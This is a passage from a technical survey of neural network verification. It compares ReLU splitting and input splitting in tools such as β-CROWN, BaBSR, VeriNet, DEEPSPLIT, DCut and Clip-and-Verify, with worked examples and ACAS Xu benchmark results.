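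In a deeper network, β-CROWN works backward from the output, replacing each layer's values with formulas in the previous layer's values. When it reaches a split ReLU, it adds β times that ReLU's input z to the formula, with a sign that depends on whether the case is z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0. Because z is still a variable at this point, β-CROWN does not need an exact formula for it in terms of the network's inputs. It can therefore apply the true constraint on z in any layer and in any order, which removes the technical reason for splitting layer by layer.

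The program also searches for the best slope, α, of each lower line, whereas Neurify and CROWN set the slope by a fixed rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that with the best α and β, and with the neurons' ranges held fixed, the bound equals the optimum of a linear program that uses the full triangle for every overestimated ReLU and all the split constraints. So in principle, the method loses no precision by avoiding the solver. In their ablation, optimising β helped more than optimising α.

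Some combinations of splits contradict each other, so no input satisfies them all. A linear solver detects such a case immediately. In β-CROWN, contradictory constraints let the optimisation improve the bound without limit, and the program closes the case once the bound passes the required value. A few gradient steps may not get that far, and the program then keeps searching a case it could have closed. This takes extra time but cannot produce a false proof. Once the program has split every overestimated ReLU, the remaining optimisation over β is concave, so a careful search is certain to reach the optimum, and the completeness argument is then the same as for Neurify.

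The time needed per branch fell sharply. On the Base network, BaBSR with a linear solver examined 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds on average, or about 2.3 seconds per branch. β-CROWN with the same ranking examined 509,609 branches in 226 seconds, or less than half a millisecond per branch, and timeouts fell from 36 to 6. The figures for the older verifiers come from earlier publications that used different hardware, but that alone is unlikely to explain a factor of about 5,000.

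A GPU accounts for part of the progress on this benchmark because it can process 1,024 cases at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN with FSB on a single processor core. On the Deep network, where both versions examined an average of 41 branches, the GPU was about eight times as fast. On the Base network, the solver-based version settled 64 properties, the single core settled 96, and the GPU settled 97 after examining 26 times as many branches as the single core. Most of the progress therefore came from the method, and the GPU's speed added little because the number of cases can double with every further split.

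β-CROWN also gives up some precision to save time. It could tighten the ranges of all the neurons after every split, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues found this too slow. In their experiments it computes the ranges once at the start and afterwards updates only those of the split ReLUs. The program thereby gives up most of the indirect effect that DEEPSPLIT's ranking tries to predict. The best ranking probably depends on what a verifier recomputes after a split, so DEEPSPLIT's factor of 13.6 might not carry over to β-CROWN.

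The verifier α,β-CROWN, which uses this method, won the 2021 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. For four small fully connected MNIST networks, Wang, Zhang and colleagues still used the solver Gurobi to compute tighter ranges before the search began.

### Using spurious counterexamples

Later verifiers changed Neurify's test of concrete inputs on the real network less than its other additions. The test helps a verifier find violations early. Planet, which reports a violation only after it has fixed the mode of every ReLU, found none of the violations in Bunel and colleagues' ACAS Xu tests. Their own methods, which like Neurify try concrete inputs in every subproblem, found most of them quickly.

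BaBSR runs the real network on each solution from its linear solver, as Neurify does. It may not have taken this step from Neurify, since any branch-and-bound method for minimisation needs upper bounds on the minimum, and the network's output at any allowed input provides one. VeriNet does build on Neurify's version, by starting a gradient search from each spurious solution. The search reduces the correct label's lead over the rival and moves the input back into the allowed box after every step. DEEPSPLIT extends this search from image classification to other kinds of property, including those of ACAS Xu.

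β-CROWN has no solver to supply candidates, but it can test the input at which its final linear formula takes its worst value. That input may lie outside the case under examination, because a multiplier only penalises a broken constraint and doesn't forbid it. This does no harm. The input still lies in the original region, so if the real network violates the property there, the counterexample is genuine.

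A verifier can also use a spurious counterexample to choose which ReLU to split, though Neurify does not. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) describes one such rule, Sum of Infeasibilities, which prefers ReLUs whose values in the solver's current solution are far from what a real ReLU would output. For g, scoring ReLUs by these gaps selects the second, which is the split that works and the one that both BaBSR and VeriNet miss. The idea is closer to Reluplex, which also chose its splits based on which ReLUs the current solution kept violating.

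### Learning which rule to follow

Swisa and Katz argue that no fixed rule for choosing splits is best for every network, or even for every stage of one search. They used reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses splits in Marabou, a verifier Katz helped develop. For each undecided ReLU, the program receives the input range and the scores from several existing rules. The rules include BaBSR, Sum of Infeasibilities and Polarity, which prioritizes ReLUs whose input ranges are balanced around zero. The program then picks a ReLU to split and which of its two cases to examine first.

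Training from scratch produced no overall gain, so Swisa and Katz first trained the program to imitate the existing rules and then trained it by trial and error. Training took about two hours and used about 5% of the queries. They tested the program on properties φ1 to φ4 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks and on 3,000 robustness queries for one of those networks, with one processor core and a one-hour limit. Marabou solved more queries with the program than with its built-in rules, and its average time fell by between 5.88% and 56.20%, depending on the setting.

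These results cover only the lower part of the search tree, because in every version Marabou made the first three splits with a rule called Pseudo-Impact, which tracks how much earlier splits on each ReLU helped. The learned choices also need training for each family of queries, which is worthwhile only when someone has many related queries to answer.

The training penalty may limit what the program can learn about early splits. After each split, the penalty is the number of splits in the resulting subtree divided by 2^k − 1, where k is the number of ReLUs still undecided. With k = 30, even a subtree of 10,000 splits gives a penalty of only about 0.00001, almost the same as for a perfect choice. When many ReLUs are undecided, the program therefore probably relies mostly on the rules it imitated.

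### Neurify's ideas in later tools

| Part of Neurify | Outcome | In later tools |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting an overestimated ReLU into two cases | Kept | BaBSR, VeriNet, DEEPSPLIT and β-CROWN all do this, as Reluplex and Planet did before Neurify |
| Scoring all the ReLUs in one backward pass | Kept | BaBSR does this, and FSB uses cheap scores to draw up its shortlist |
| The gradient as the score | Dropped | BaBSR and VeriNet estimate the gain in the bound, DEEPSPLIT adds the effect on later ReLUs, and FSB tries out the best candidates |
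| Splitting layer by layer | Dropped | BaBSR, VeriNet, DEEPSPLIT and β-CROWN can choose a ReLU from any layer |
| Two parallel lines around an overestimated ReLU | Changed | VeriNet keeps both, DEEPSPLIT adds a second bound with DeepPoly's lower line, and β-CROWN optimises the lower line's slope |
| A linear program with only the inputs as variables | Changed | VeriNet keeps it, DEEPSPLIT adds a variable for each overestimated ReLU, and β-CROWN uses multipliers instead of a solver |
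| Depth-first search | Changed | BaBSR takes the case with the worst bound first, and β-CROWN processes many cases at once |
| Testing the solver's input on the real network | Kept | BaBSR does the same, VeriNet and DEEPSPLIT add a gradient search, and β-CROWN tests the worst point of its linear formula |

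## Where later verifiers still halve the inputs

On image classifiers, α,β-CROWN splits ReLUs. On ACAS Xu it halves input ranges, as ReluVal did. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a tutorial for the company's MATLAB software, reprints the settings that the verifier's developers published for this benchmark in 2023. These are the main ones:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
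|---|---|---|
| Input splitting | on | halves input ranges instead of splitting ReLUs |
| Batch size | 1,000 | bounds up to 1,000 boxes at once |
| Bounding method | CROWN | uses a fixed rule for the lower line |
| Enhanced bounding method | α-CROWN | optimises the lower line's slope in cases that take too long |
| Branching method | "naive", then "sb" | changes how the program chooses an input in those cases |

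Alberti's *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files* includes a copy of the file with some of the developers' comments. The comment beside "naive" is "Split on input space". The file doesn't define "sb", but it sets a threshold on coefficients for this rule, so the rule probably weights each input's range by its coefficient in the output formula, much like ReluVal's smear score.

Other current verifiers also split inputs. α,β-CROWN came first of 13 tools in the 2026 competition, which is described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). PyRAT, which came third, splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones. CORA, which came sixth, splits inputs and ReLUs at once.

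### Why halving works with five inputs

Halving an input's range can narrow the range of every neuron that depends on it, from the first layer to the last. To benefit fully, the program has to recompute all these ranges for each new box. That takes little time with 300 ReLUs but much more on a large network. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, where recomputing the ranges can take 10 seconds per subproblem. To save this time, β-CROWN mostly keeps its initial ranges after a ReLU split.

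Halving an input box also produces two smaller boxes, so the program doesn't need a linear solver or β-CROWN's multipliers, and it never has to check whether its splits contradict each other.

Input splitting is easy to run in large batches because ten numbers describe an ACAS Xu box and every box goes through the same calculation. β-CROWN also processes ReLU splits in batches, but it has to optimise the multipliers for each case. In Zhou and colleagues' figures for ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN with input splitting examined about 7.2 million boxes in 281 seconds, or roughly 25,000 per second.

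### The same bounds with two kinds of split

None of this shows that input splitting beats ReLU splitting when the bounds are equally good. Bunel and colleagues tested that more directly with two simple verifiers, BaB and reluBaB. Both use linear programs to bound every neuron's value and the output, and random sampling to look for counterexamples. BaB halves the widest input range, while reluBaB splits the first overestimated ReLU it finds.

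On 188 ACAS Xu properties, with one processor core and a two-hour limit, splitting ReLUs and splitting inputs gave similar results. Bunel and colleagues conclude that splitting ReLUs instead of inputs "does not contribute much" on networks with few inputs. Choosing which input to halve mattered more. A third verifier, BaBSB, uses the same linear programs as BaB but first computes a quick bound for each possible halving and picks the most promising one. On a subset of 20 properties, this cut the number of boxes by a factor of about ten. BaBSB settled 98.4% of all the properties within one hour, while Reluplex settled 79.3% within two hours.

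Neurify's ACAS Xu table cannot isolate the effect of the splitting method, because several things changed at once and Neurify probably still halved inputs in those runs. BaB and reluBaB differ only in how they split, so comparing them does isolate that effect.

The ACAS Xu test, however, compares a crude rule for choosing inputs with a crude rule for choosing ReLUs. BaBSR, which ranks ReLUs better, was left out because it uses looser bounds. The test may also understate the advantage of halving inputs because it uses linear programs. These let reluBaB use each new constraint when it recomputes the ranges of later neurons, which a quick method that works only on boxes cannot do. At about two seconds per part, they are also far too slow for a search through millions of boxes.

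Results on other small networks are mixed. Bunel and colleagues also tested 500 properties of a collision-prediction network with six inputs and 59 hidden units. Most verifiers, including BaB, settled nearly all of them within about ten seconds each, but reluBaB was much slower. ReLU splitting alone can't explain reluBaB's slowness, since Reluplex and Planet also split ReLUs and were among the fastest.

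On the TwinStream networks, the two input-splitting methods did worst, probably because splitting one ReLU in these networks settles two. The networks have only 5 to 25 inputs, so halving the inputs isn't always the better choice when there are few of them.

### Halving the input that causes the error

ReluVal's smear score measures how far an input can move the output, rather than how much of the error in the bound comes from that input. Kern and colleagues therefore replaced it in their optimised symbolic interval propagation, which combines sloped bounds like Neurify's with input splitting. For each input, they add up the absolute values of its coefficients in the lower and upper formulas of every overestimated ReLU, then multiply the sum by half the width of the input's range. The program halves the range of the input with the highest result.

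The difference is easy to see in a small example. Let x and y range over [−1, 1], and let

f = 5 · ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(y).

The first ReLU is always on, so its formula is exact. The second is overestimated. Neurify's lower line for it is y/2, which gives an upper bound on f of 15.5, while the true maximum is 15. Halving y, unlike halving x, removes this error, because the second ReLU is then always off in one half and always on in the other.

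The smear score is 10 for x and 2 for y. Without the monotonicity shortcut, a program that follows this score would halve x three times on the way to the maximum before trying y. Kern and colleagues' score is 0 for x and 2 for y, so their program halves y immediately. Their score has the opposite weakness of counting every overestimated ReLU in full, even one that barely affects the output.

They tested their changes on properties φ1 to φ4 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, removing one change at a time:

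| Version | Settled, of 180 | Total seconds on settled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 178 | 53 |
| Midpoints as test inputs | 178 | 66 |
| Without the new input score | 177 | 346 |
| Without fresh variables | 169 | 1,391 |

The new score made the program about 6.6 times as fast. The version without it probably halved the widest input range, which is the rule in the code that Kern and colleagues built on. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the speedup the smear score would also have achieved.

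The fresh variables, which tighten the bounds, mattered more. For up to 20 overestimated ReLUs, the program gives each one's output its own variable and passes that variable to later layers. This lets it combine paths from the same ReLU before substituting the bounds. Neurify's released code does this too, but requires the two lines that bound the ReLU to be parallel.

The version in the second row tests the midpoint of each box, as ReluVal does. The full version tests the corner where the upper formula is highest. This resembles how Neurify finds candidates, but needs no solver because the region is still a box. Testing the corner cut the time spent on violated properties from 26 seconds to 13.

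### Cutting along a slanted plane

Halving an input always cuts the region parallel to one of its sides. Hjort and Rezine built DCut, which can cut in any direction. They started from ReluVal's code, added Neurify's relaxation, and took the direction of each cut from the formulas of an overestimated ReLU. Their example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs. With x and y between 0 and 1,

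f = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) = max(x, y),

and the property to prove is f ≤ 1.

The first ReLU is always on, and Neurify's line for the second gives an upper bound of 1.5. The property holds with no margin, so halving the inputs improves the bound but never completes the proof. In a square of width w at the corner (1, 1), the bound is 1 + w/2, which stays above 1 however small the square is.

DCut instead cuts the square along the line y = x, where the second ReLU switches on. It then proceeds as follows for the half where y ≥ x:

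1. It chooses new axes for the inputs, one of them at right angles to the cut.
2. It uses linear programs to find the smallest box along these axes that contains the half.
3. It bounds the network over this tilted box and records which ReLUs are now always on or always off.
4. It bounds the network again in the original coordinates, keeping what it learned about the ReLUs.

The tilted box has twice the area of the triangle it encloses, and the bound in step 3 is still 1.5. But the second ReLU is now known to be on, so in step 4 f simplifies to x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1. In the other half the ReLU is off and f = x, so one cut proves the property.

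Like Neurify, DCut chooses a ReLU and divides the inputs where its formula equals zero. Neurify keeps the original box and gives the new constraint to a linear solver when it checks the output. DCut makes the constraint one side of a new box, so the cut can also narrow the ranges of all the other neurons, as halving an input does. In deeper layers, where a ReLU's lower and upper formulas may differ, DCut adds a third case for inputs where the ReLU's mode remains uncertain.

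Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks and properties from the ReluVal paper. DCut examined fewer parts in 93.53% of cases but was faster in only 11.58%. On one network, it proved φ3 with 64 final parts, while ReluVal needed 33,000. DCut's final parts had a lower average depth in just under half of the cases, so it often closed many branches early and then had to search deeper in the rest. It was usually slower because it solves linear programs, about ten for each new box, as in LayerSAR.

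The reduction in parts is weaker evidence for slanted cuts than it appears. DCut uses Neurify's relaxation, and Hjort and Rezine do not mention adding it to ReluVal. The relaxation's tighter bounds alone would probably reduce the number of parts by a lot, so ReluVal with the same relaxation would have been a fairer baseline.

### Slanted planes without a linear solver

*Clip-and-Verify*, now part of α,β-CROWN, uses slanted planes to shrink ordinary boxes. A bound that fails to prove a property on a whole box often still proves it on part of the box. The output formula defines a plane between the two parts, and the program shrinks the box to fit the unproved part. For a single plane, this takes one short calculation per input.

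This method can prove the running example, f = ReLU(2x + y) + ReLU(−x − 2y) ≤ 3.5, with no splits. On the full square, SLR's upper formula exceeds 3.5 only where x − y > 1. The smallest box around that region is the quarter where x is in [0, 1] and y is in [−1, 0]. Bounding the network again on this quarter gives an upper bound of about 2.67, which completes the proof.

A more precise version, complete clipping, uses the planes directly when it bounds individual neurons. It uses the same kind of multiplier as β-CROWN, but for a single plane it finds the multiplier's best value exactly by checking the points where a coefficient changes sign. For the earlier bound |2 − β| + |2.5 − 2β| + 1.5, these points are β = 2 and β = 1.25, and β = 1.25 is optimal.

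Zhou and colleagues report these results for ACAS Xu:

| Version of α,β-CROWN | Properties proved | Boxes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input splitting only | 138 | 7,154,387 | 281 |
| With shrinking, after each split | 139 | 2,557,715 | 150 |
| With complete clipping | 139 | 1,533,068 | 169 |

Complete clipping needed the fewest boxes but took slightly longer than shrinking alone. The time in the first row appears to come from the 2024 competition, so different hardware may account for some of the speedup.

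Clipping matters more on harder problems. For one controller of a simulated drone, α,β-CROWN with input splitting alone did not finish within three days. With shrinking, it finished in 58 hours using 2.6 billion boxes, and with complete clipping, it finished in 22 hours using 1.1 billion.

The method also works with ReLU splits. If a case requires a ReLU's input to be at least 0, the upper formula for that input must also be at least 0, which gives another plane for tightening the bounds. α,β-CROWN splits ReLUs on two networks that classify small colour photographs into 100 categories, and there clipping raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 out of 200.
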